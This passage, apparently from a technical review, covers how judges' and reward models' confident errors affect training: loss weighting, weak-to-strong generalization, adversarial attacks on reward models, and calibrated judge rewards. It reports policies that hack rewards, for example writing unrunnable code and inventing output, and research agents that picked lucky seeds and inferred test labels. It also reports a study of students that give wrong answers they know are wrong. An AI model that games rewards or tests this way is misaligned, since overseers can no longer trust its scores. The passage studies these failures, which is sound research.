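| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Absolute error | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Under log loss, an error made at 0.99 confidence produces a gradient on the logit 1.65 times as large as an error made at 0.6. The ratio is 2.2 under focal loss and about 0.07 under the Brier score. Focal loss adds emphasis on errors mostly by giving easy cases less weight, which helps when easy cases vastly outnumber errors.

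Reward models trained on pairs usually apply log loss to $m$, the better response's score minus the worse one's. The gradient of this loss with respect to $m$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.98 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by four points, 0.5 when it scores them equally, and 0.02 when it ranks them correctly by four points.

The right choice depends on how accurate the labels are, because training can't distinguish a confident error from a correct verdict with a wrong label. Suppose an evaluator gives 10,000 verdicts at 0.99 confidence, of which 100 are wrong and another 200 are right but have wrong labels. Under log loss, the real errors contribute a total logit gradient of 99 toward the truth, and the wrong labels contribute 198 away from it. Doubling the weight of every confident disagreement doubles both. Using absolute error instead reduces them to about 1 and 2, which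 protects the evaluator from the wrong labels but leaves its own errors in place.

If reviewers check the 300 disagreements and correct the 200 labels, training with log loss will move the evaluator toward the correct answers. Log loss is therefore a good default when labels are reliable, and focal loss is worth trying if easy cases far outnumber hard ones. A noise-robust loss is safer if the labels are noisy and nobody can check them. A developer can also use log loss for the errors that reviewers have confirmed and a noise-robust loss for everything else.

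Retraining can still give confirmed errors too much weight. Attenberg and colleagues warned that oversampling a model's biggest mistakes can be disastrous, much as a few outliers can ruin a straight-line fit. They also noted that boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the cases a model gets wrong, often works very well. REFORM's experiments with 10% extra data and with failures alone suggest that the proportion matters, though they included no proportions in between.

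Some methods designed to use confident mistakes give them less weight than less confident ones. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) select wrong mathematical solutions in which a small model had high confidence. But their weighting formula adds $1-c$, where $c$ is the model's confidence in its final answer, so a wrong solution at 0.99 gets less weight than one at 0.6, all else being equal.

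Extra weight also distorts calibration. If 1% of outputs of some kind are bad and each bad one counts ten times in training, the evaluator will learn to predict that about 9% are bad. A pipeline then needs to correct the evaluator's probabilities on an unweighted sample before comparing them with a threshold.

### Narrow patches and new blind spots

Retraining an evaluator on its errors can fix those errors without fixing similar ones. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared two ways of using errors that small text classifiers had made with confidence above 0.65. The simpler way was to add the errors to the training data with correct labels. The other was to have a person or GPT-3.5 describe an error's apparent cause, guess at related causes, and write new examples of each cause.

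Across three tasks, two classifiers and two tools that alter text to cause mistakes, correcting the labels reduced confident errors on new cases by about 10%. New examples from GPT-3.5 reduced them by 22% and new examples from people by 15%, while accuracy on unaltered text changed by no more than about one percentage point. The effect of the examples from people varied more. They cut one classifier's confident errors by more than half on one task, but confident errors rose by 5% on another, which some participants had misunderstood. The examples from people cost $1,072, and those from GPT-3.5 cost $46.

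Training against one kind of failure may offer little protection against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained versions of a reward model against different attacks and then tried every attack on each version. Three attacks edit a bad response for up to 512 rounds or until it outscores the good one. The fourth adds an unrelated sentence to a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

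| Trained against | Simple typing and word-order edits | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All three, plus small changes to the model's inputs | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

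Each kind of training worked best or nearly best against its own attack, and the combination did best overall. But no version was trained on plausible word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time, though the combined training raised the average number of rounds it took from 49 to 83.

Fixing one error can also make others easier to cause. The researchers ran the same experiment on a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Training it against attacks that use unrelated sentences cut their success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%. But gradient-guided swaps then succeeded every time, up from 97.9%, and needed an average of 52 rounds instead of 62.

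Combined training still produced slightly better policies. Gemini 3 Flash preferred responses from a policy trained with the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons, and responses from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. A version with stronger combined training did worse than the ordinary reward model on ordinary preference data, yet the policies trained with it were about as good. Accuracy on ordinary preference data therefore doesn't fully predict how well a reward model will hold up during policy training, when the policy can find errors by itself.

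### Testing on errors the evaluator has never seen

Testing an evaluator on the errors used to retrain it can't show whether it has improved on other errors. Holding back a random fifth of the errors is only slightly better. If they all involve long, bad answers, the held-back fifth will too, and a fix that works only on such answers will pass. Holding back a whole kind of error is a harder test. A developer could train on long answers and misspellings, then test on invented citations.

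REFORM's test only partly meets this standard. A different model wrote the altered responses, which helps, but REFORM's own search had also found failures involving wordy, misspelled and capitalized text. Adv-RM stopped when its own search found no more failures, but a different search might still find some. Running REFORM's search on a reward model that Adv-RM has repaired, or paying people to try to fool that model, would help show whether any remain.

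The developer also needs to audit a random sample of the retrained evaluator's confident verdicts, because no search can measure how common confident errors are. If the audit finds errors, the developer can train on them, but the next audit needs new cases.

Retraining can help even when the verdict stays wrong. If the evaluator's confidence in a bad output falls from 0.99 to 0.7, a pipeline with a threshold of 0.9 will send the case to review. Lippmann and colleagues saw such a shift, with the largest reductions in errors at the highest confidence levels. But retraining also changes the confidence of correct verdicts, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. The developer has to set a new threshold using cases that were not used in the retraining.

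## Weak-to-strong training: letting a student overrule its supervisor

Retraining an evaluator requires someone to find and confirm its errors. If the model in training is more capable than its evaluator, nobody may be able to do that, in which case the evaluator's confident errors stay in the training labels. Weak-to-strong training is a way of trying to train a good model on those labels despite the errors.

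Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the approach at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. The small model, called the supervisor, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, called the student, trains on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, the researchers also train a copy of it on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three:

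$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{copy trained on correct labels}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, PGR is 50%. A student as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and a less accurate one has a negative PGR.

The models resembled GPT-4 in design, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, even with ordinary training on the supervisors' labels. On 22 language tasks, median PGR was about 25% for the largest gap in size between student and supervisor. When students were trained as reward models on ChatGPT data, PGR was usually only about 10%.

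### The auxiliary confidence loss

Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with the supervisor, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f_t)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability for one of two answers and $f_w$ is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, which is log loss extended to targets between 0 and 1. The term $\hat f_t$ is the student's own answer, hardened to 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The threshold adjusts for each batch so that half of the batch hardens to 1, which suits tasks where each answer is right about half the time.

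The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The two terms have the same form, so using this loss is equivalent to training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f_t$.

Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, which hardens to 1. If the supervisor gives that answer a probability of $w$, the blended target favors it only when

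$$(1-\alpha)w+\alpha>0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \alpha>\frac{0.5-w}{1-w}.$$

A confidently wrong supervisor with $w=0.05$ requires an $\alpha$ above 0.47, while a hesitant one with $w=0.4$ requires only 0.17. The table shows the probability that the blended target assigns to the right answer, and adds a case where the student is wrong instead.

| $\alpha$ | Student right, supervisor confidently wrong (0.05) | Student right, supervisor hesitantly wrong (0.4) | Student wrong, supervisor confidently right (0.95) |
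|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

The student therefore needs a much larger $\alpha$ to overrule a supervisor's confident errors. Even at $\alpha=0.5$, the confident error pulls the student from 0.8 toward 0.53. At $\alpha=0.75$, the target is 0.76, so the student's answer hardly moves.

The gradual rise in $\alpha$ also matters. With a maximum of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.17 after about 4% of training but doesn't reach 0.47 until about 13%. Until then, the target for the confident error favors the wrong answer, and the student may learn that answer before its own gets enough weight in the loss.

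### Where the loss helped and where it didn't

On the language tasks, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. It also failed on some tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

The weak results for small students make sense. When a student and its supervisor disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. A student that is much more accurate than its supervisor will be right in most disagreements, so giving its answer more weight corrects more labels than it spoils. When the two are about equally accurate, the extra weight spoils about as many labels as it corrects.

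Because of the moving threshold, the loss also works only on tasks with a few possible answers. Other methods gave the best results elsewhere. For chess puzzles, it helped to train a series of progressively larger models, with each one labeling data for the next. For reward models, the best method was to train the student to predict the text of the conversations before it saw any preference labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

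### How students copy their supervisors' mistakes

If a student were always right, it would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some errors. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before they had seen all the data once.

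Stopping training at the best moment would help, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With ordinary training on the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by about 15 points over stopping according to the supervisor's labels. With the confidence loss, the gain would have been only about 5 points, because students copied fewer errors. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

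How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on their pattern. When the researchers reversed labels at random, students with enough data could become much more accurate than their labels. But when they reversed the labels of the longest examples, students learned the errors quickly. This is worrying because AI judges commonly have a bias toward long answers.

In the most extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Compared with the original tasks, PGR fell from roughly 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training and from roughly 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The original results may therefore overstate how well students would do under human supervision. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a future model may predict people's mistakes far more easily than these students predicted a small model's.

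Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters for students that learn linearly from their labels, with mistakes measured by squared error. Such a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Two sets of supervisors can therefore have the same average squared error of 5 but produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

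One of their examples uses three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth 1 or −1. The student can learn any combination of $u$ and $z$ but can't represent $v$. The supervisor's label is $2u+z+v$, so the student learns $2u+z$. The next table compares two possible truths.

| True value | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $u/2+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-u/2-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

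In the first case the supervisor is right about $v$, so losing that part makes the student worse, while in the second the supervisor is wrong about $v$, so losing it makes the student better. The supervisor's labels are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can show whether training on them will help.

The example includes another supervisor, whose labels don't change either. Comparing supervisors, like comparing the judges on a jury, can't reveal an error they share, but a few correct labels can. The theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, where the student's response to its labels isn't linear, but the conclusion about shared errors doesn't depend on linearity.

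### Choosing when to use the supervisor's label

The confidence loss uses the same $\alpha$ for every question. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead choose between the student's answer and the supervisor's label for each question. They train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using a separate dataset with correct labels. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, after a small adjustment toward the labels of similar questions.

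They tested this on three sets of yes/no questions, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives PGR.

| Supervisor and method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2, selective | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, ordinary training | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
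| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ (62.2% of answers right, compared with 64.9%). The selective method did better in every column, but it also had correct labels from the extra dataset. Those labels don't explain the whole gain. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, a student that trained on the same labels but never used its own answers had a PGR of only 29.7% on CosmosQA.

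The method gives little protection against confident supervisor errors on questions the student doesn't expect to get right. The adjustment gives the supervisor's label a weight of 0.9 and the labels of similar questions a weight of 0.1. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 and every similar question has the right label, the adjusted target is only 0.145.

The student's prediction of its own ability can also fail on new tasks. After training on school science questions, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on GSM8K's math problems. On such problems, the student would often replace a correct label with its own wrong answer.

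Another approach is to discard unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the labels with the highest supervisor confidence helped only when the labels were very bad, at about 60% accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, argue that filtering by confidence often favors labels that are confidently wrong. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is right, then keep the labels it scores highest.

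In one test, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2-1B labeled multiple-choice questions to train a student, the 13-billion-parameter version. The student answered 73.8% of test questions correctly before training. Training on labels selected according to the supervisor's confidence raised this to 75.1%, barely more than the 74.7% for randomly selected labels. With the trust function, the student reached 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels.

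The trust function had learned from correct labels on a different set of multiple-choice questions. It works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A pipeline would therefore need some reliable labels for each kind of task, though not necessarily for the cases it has to judge.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for better weak-to-strong training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 23% on chat preferences. The agents reached 97% in five days, with a student of 4 billion parameters and a supervisor of 0.5 billion.

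Their methods treated confident labels differently. One, with a PGR of 93%, compared each label with a probe on the student's activations and gave almost no weight to examples where the two disagreed. Another, at 75%, preferred labels with a probability near 0.11 or 0.89, on the theory that a more confident supervisor may be relying on a shortcut. A third, at 68%, started with the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about. High confidence evidently isn't a reliable reason to keep a label or to drop it.

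These scores may be too high, because the agents could test their predictions without limit, and some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds or working out test labels. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding. A different method, which had scored 78%, gained only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, which is within the range of chance. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, so the student had no good basis for overruling its supervisor.

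### Reverse KL

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, change how the loss measures disagreement. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the student in the same way as forward KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities using the supervisor's probabilities as weights. Reverse KL uses the student's probabilities instead:

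$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_w)=\sum_i f_i\ln\frac{f_i}{f_{w,i}}$$

Both losses are lowest when the student copies the supervisor exactly. They differ in how strongly each example pulls the student along the way. For a yes/no question, let $f$ and $w$ be the probabilities that the student and supervisor give to the right answer. The gradients with respect to the student's logit are

$$f-w\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\left[\ln\frac{f}{1-f}-\ln\frac{w}{1-w}\right].$$

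| Student's probability for the right answer | Supervisor's probability | Pull toward the wrong answer, forward KL | Pull toward the wrong answer, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Reverse KL weakens an error's pull on the student by more than a quarter when the supervisor is unsure, but by less than a tenth when the supervisor's confidence is 0.95. At 0.999, it strengthens the pull. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. Reverse KL protects the student well only when the student is already nearly certain.

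The researchers trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to tell more harmless or more helpful responses from worse ones. Each student saw 4,000 labels from its supervisor. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. A related loss, reverse cross-entropy, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. Combining it with the confidence loss also improved results.

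Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL must beat its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers exactly and that the set of models it can learn is convex, meaning that the set includes every weighted average of its members. The student did worse than its supervisor in two of the 12 combinations, so the guarantee doesn't always hold in practice.

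### When the supervisor was right

The confidence loss does not distinguish a student's error from a supervisor's. If the student gives the right answer a probability of only 0.2 and the supervisor gives it 0.95, the blended target favors the wrong answer once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.47. The same threshold applies when a correct student overrules an equally confident supervisor that is wrong. When $\alpha$ is 0.75, even a supervisor that is certain of the right answer can raise its target probability only to 0.25 if the student disagrees.

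Hardening makes the problem worse because it discards the student's level of confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, predictions of 0.49 and 0.01 both become 0. Training can then turn a slight leaning toward a wrong answer into a confident error. Reverse KL has a similar weakness, since a correct supervisor has almost no effect on a student that is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

A student might also disagree because its training has given it other aims. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained students to prefer harmless responses while also giving them a conflicting goal. In some runs the loss directly rewarded harmful choices, and in others the student also trained on data about helpfulness. They then looked at the answers that the conflict had changed from right to wrong.

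In almost every experiment, some of these new errors fell on cases where the student knew the right answer and the supervisor didn't. A model counted as knowing the answer if its confidence passed 0.75. The share of such errors grew with the capability gap between the models. Part of that growth is expected, because a more capable student knows more that its supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues call the pattern deception, but it doesn't show that the student intended to hide its errors.

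The pattern is still a problem for the confidence loss. A supervisor that knows little about a case tends to give a hesitant label, so even a small $\alpha$ lets the student overrule it. If the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the student rejects that answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.17 is enough to make the target favor the wrong answer. The selective method is also vulnerable, because it relies on the student's estimate of what it knows. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate might not be reliable for such a student.

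### Checking the disagreements

To decide whether a student should be allowed to overrule its supervisor, a developer can have reviewers settle a random sample of the disagreements between the two. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of 10,000 yes/no questions, the student is right on 85%, and they disagree on 2,500. The student must then be right in 2,000 of the disagreements and the supervisor in 500. Always siding with the student would correct 2,000 labels and make 500 correct ones wrong.

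A sample of 200 disagreements would include about 40 in which the supervisor was right. If most of those 40 concerned dangerous requests, the developer could set $\alpha$ to zero for such requests or send those disagreements to people, and let the student overrule the supervisor on other requests.

The student and supervisor give the same wrong answer on another 1,000 questions, so the blended target favors that answer whatever the value of $\alpha$, and finding these errors requires a random audit.

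## Calibrated Decision Rewards: using a judge's confidence as a training reward

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, so its errors don't become more common. But reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers the judge scores highly. If the judge confidently overrates a rare kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer most of the time.

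### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

Random errors are the milder case. Suppose a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so only the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers matters. The errors shrink that gap from 1 to 0.7. In general, random errors multiply the gap by Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus the two error rates (here 1 − 0.2 − 0.1).

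*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyzes how a judge's errors affect training. When $J$ is above zero, right answers still become more common, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. With unlimited training and no other constraints, a judge with random errors would produce the same final accuracy as a perfect one, provided $J$ is above zero.

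Evidence from real training runs is limited, but some runs come close to testing this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions.

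Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker that was perfect except for one planted flaw. In one version it passed any answer containing "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracy at 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

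The policy writes "Certainly" before its ordinary working, so rewarding the word does little direct harm. But once nearly every answer contains it, nearly all of them earn full reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from. The "python" flaw was worse because the policy began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. One flawed checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the truth, and accuracy leveled off. When the researchers limited the accepted errors to one direction, the checker passed fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse. They suspect that the one-sided errors pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

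Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first almost all of Qwen's correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

AI judges have flaws of this kind even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to pass answers that opened with a stock reasoning phrase. After training against this judge, the policy gave "Thought Process:" as its entire output 94% of the time.

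### How a small scoring error takes over

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward against this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$.

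Suppose the starting policy writes one bad answer for every 30 good ones, and the judge scores the bad one 0.97 and the good ones 0.90. With $\beta=0.01$, training raises the odds of a bad answer from 1:30 to $e^7/30$, or about 37:1, so the share of bad answers goes from about 3% to about 97%. With a stronger penalty, $\beta=0.1$, the odds would rise only to about 1:15.

If the judge had given the bad answer 0.60 instead, training would have almost eliminated it. Reinforcement learning therefore removes many low-confidence errors on its own, as long as the policy also produces good answers that score higher, but it amplifies high-confidence errors.

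Calibration at the start of training doesn't prevent this. Suppose the policy answers 204 prompts once each. Its answers to 104 of them are right and score 0.97. The other 100 prompts are like the example above, so about three of their answers are bad and score 0.97. Of all the answers with that score, 97% are right, which matches the score. After training, about 97 of the 100 answers are bad and score 0.97, so only 52% of the answers with that score are right, even though the judge hasn't changed.

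### Turning a judge's confidence into a reward

Developers therefore need to measure calibration while the policy is training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes how FuturixAI did this with its own judge, FxAI-DM. The judge is built from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and, like JEV, returns only a probability for each permitted answer.

For each answer that the policy writes, the judge gets the problem, the answer and the question of whether the final result is correct. The researchers average its probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", as SCOPE does with pairs of responses, and then adjust the average, $p$, with a method called Platt scaling:

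$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Calibrated Decision Rewards sets $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$ using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then keeps both numbers fixed. The adjustment lowers a judge's confidence of 0.90 to 0.85, and 0.50 to 0.36. The adjusted confidence is the reward, so an answer the judge is unsure about earns partial credit.

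Platt scaling can't correct the order of two answers, and it can make a confident error worse. In the earlier example, the bad answer's score would fall from 0.97 to 0.955 and the good answer's from 0.90 to 0.848, so the gap would grow from 0.07 to almost 0.11. With $\beta=0.01$, the final odds of a bad answer would then be about 1,400:1 instead of 37:1.

### What the controls show

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on competition mathematics. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The researchers repeated the run with other rewards and kept everything else the same.

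| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Token probabilities from the underlying Qwen model | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve regardless of the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points. Here, random rewards added only 0.6 points, so the judge's scores must have caused most of the improvement.

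FxAI-DM had no access to the correct answers, yet its policy did about as well as the one trained with the answer key. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to 1.5 points.

The third row uses the Qwen model that FuturixAI built its judge from, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. FxAI-DM's 1.3-point lead over this judge could be due to chance, particularly as the researchers trained only one policy with each reward. The evidence that a judge's confidence can replace an answer key on these problems is stronger than the evidence that a developer needs a special judge to provide it.

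The judge is also about 15 times the size of the policy. A developer training a frontier model will rarely have a judge so much stronger than the policy.

### Calibration on the policy's own outputs

The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against the answer key. FxAI-DM had an ECE of 0.074 on its policy's answers, and the ordinary Qwen judge had 0.141. FxAI-DM also ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly more often, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943.

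These figures are weaker evidence about confident errors than they seem. Both judges were too cautious on average. FxAI-DM's mean reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the Qwen judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. ECE penalizes excessive caution as much as overconfidence, so a judge can halve its ECE without making fewer confident errors.

The ranking within each group of eight answers is more informative, since GRPO learns from it. When only one answer in a group was right, FxAI-DM gave it the highest reward 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the Qwen judge. With FxAI-DM, a wrong answer therefore earned at least as much as the right one in about four out of ten such groups. This did limited damage because such groups were a minority; in 57% of all groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong.

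Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed steady, and although answers grew longer, they grew just as much when training used the answer key. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which the reward and the true score diverged only after about 250 or 450 steps.

The judge is less reliable outside mathematics. Before calibration, mathematical answers it scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for code. The researchers' explanation is that a model that reads code without running it can't see which unusual input will make it fail. Refitting the calibration on 100 labeled code answers cut the ECE for code from 0.142 to 0.090, but a developer can avoid many of the errors by running the code.

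### Problems the policy mostly fails

Next, the researchers trained on only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. Here the judge became overconfident. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were.

The calibration set probably explains much of this. About 36% of its answers were right. If the hard answers differed only in being right less often, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds behind every score by

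$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}=0.36.$$

A score of 0.90 (odds of 9:1) would then mean a 77% chance of being right (odds of about 3.3:1). As the same reasoning predicts, scores were too low on the full training set, where the policy was right more often than the calibration models were.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the judge passed 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were so common that they still made up about 42% of the answers it passed.

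In this run, the reward also gave partial credit for the solution steps before the first mistake. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 when the answer key sets the reward. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. That difference could be chance, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%.

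Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled hard answers. This should bring the average score closer to the truth, but it won't help when a wrong answer outscores a right one.

### Lowering the reward when the reward model is unsure

Other methods use confidence as a warning, and reduce the reward when the reward model is unsure. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for doing this. If the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the policy should train on

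$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

A developer can estimate $\mu$ and $s$ by training several reward models and comparing their scores. With $\beta=0.01$, if the models' scores for the bad answer have a standard deviation of 0.05, the bad answer's score falls by 0.125, from 0.97 to 0.845. The good answer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, so its score falls by only 0.005, from 0.90 to 0.895. The odds of a bad answer fall to about 1:4,500.

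But if the models agree equally closely about both answers, each answer loses 0.005 and the odds are still 37:1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is only as good as its estimate of uncertainty, and cite earlier work showing that reward models in a group can share weaknesses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces an answer's influence on training rather than lowering its score. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A useful reply scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. GRPO would then discourage the useful reply and strongly reinforce the long one.

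Their reward model predicts a range for each score as well as a single number, and a wider range means more uncertainty. The method multiplies the answer's usual influence by roughly

$$\frac{s_{\mathrm{signal}}^2}{s_{\mathrm{signal}}^2+s_{\mathrm{noise}}^2},$$

where $s_{\mathrm{signal}}^2$ is the variance that comes from real differences in quality within the group and $s_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ is the uncertainty about this answer. With a signal variance of 25, an answer with a noise variance of 75 keeps a quarter of its influence, while one with a noise variance of 1 keeps 96%. If the reward model is sure that the reply full of buzzwords deserves a 20, the reply keeps almost all its influence.

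Pan and colleagues say the method reduces reward hacking, in which policies learn to earn high scores without doing good work. But their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts scores on existing data. They leave tests of the trained policies to future work, and note that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy's answers change.

### Asking a stronger judge when the reward model is unsure

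A pipeline can also include a way for the judge to request help during training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a judge that is cheap to run and requests further guidance when needed, and points out that such a judge must be able to identify the gaps in its own knowledge.

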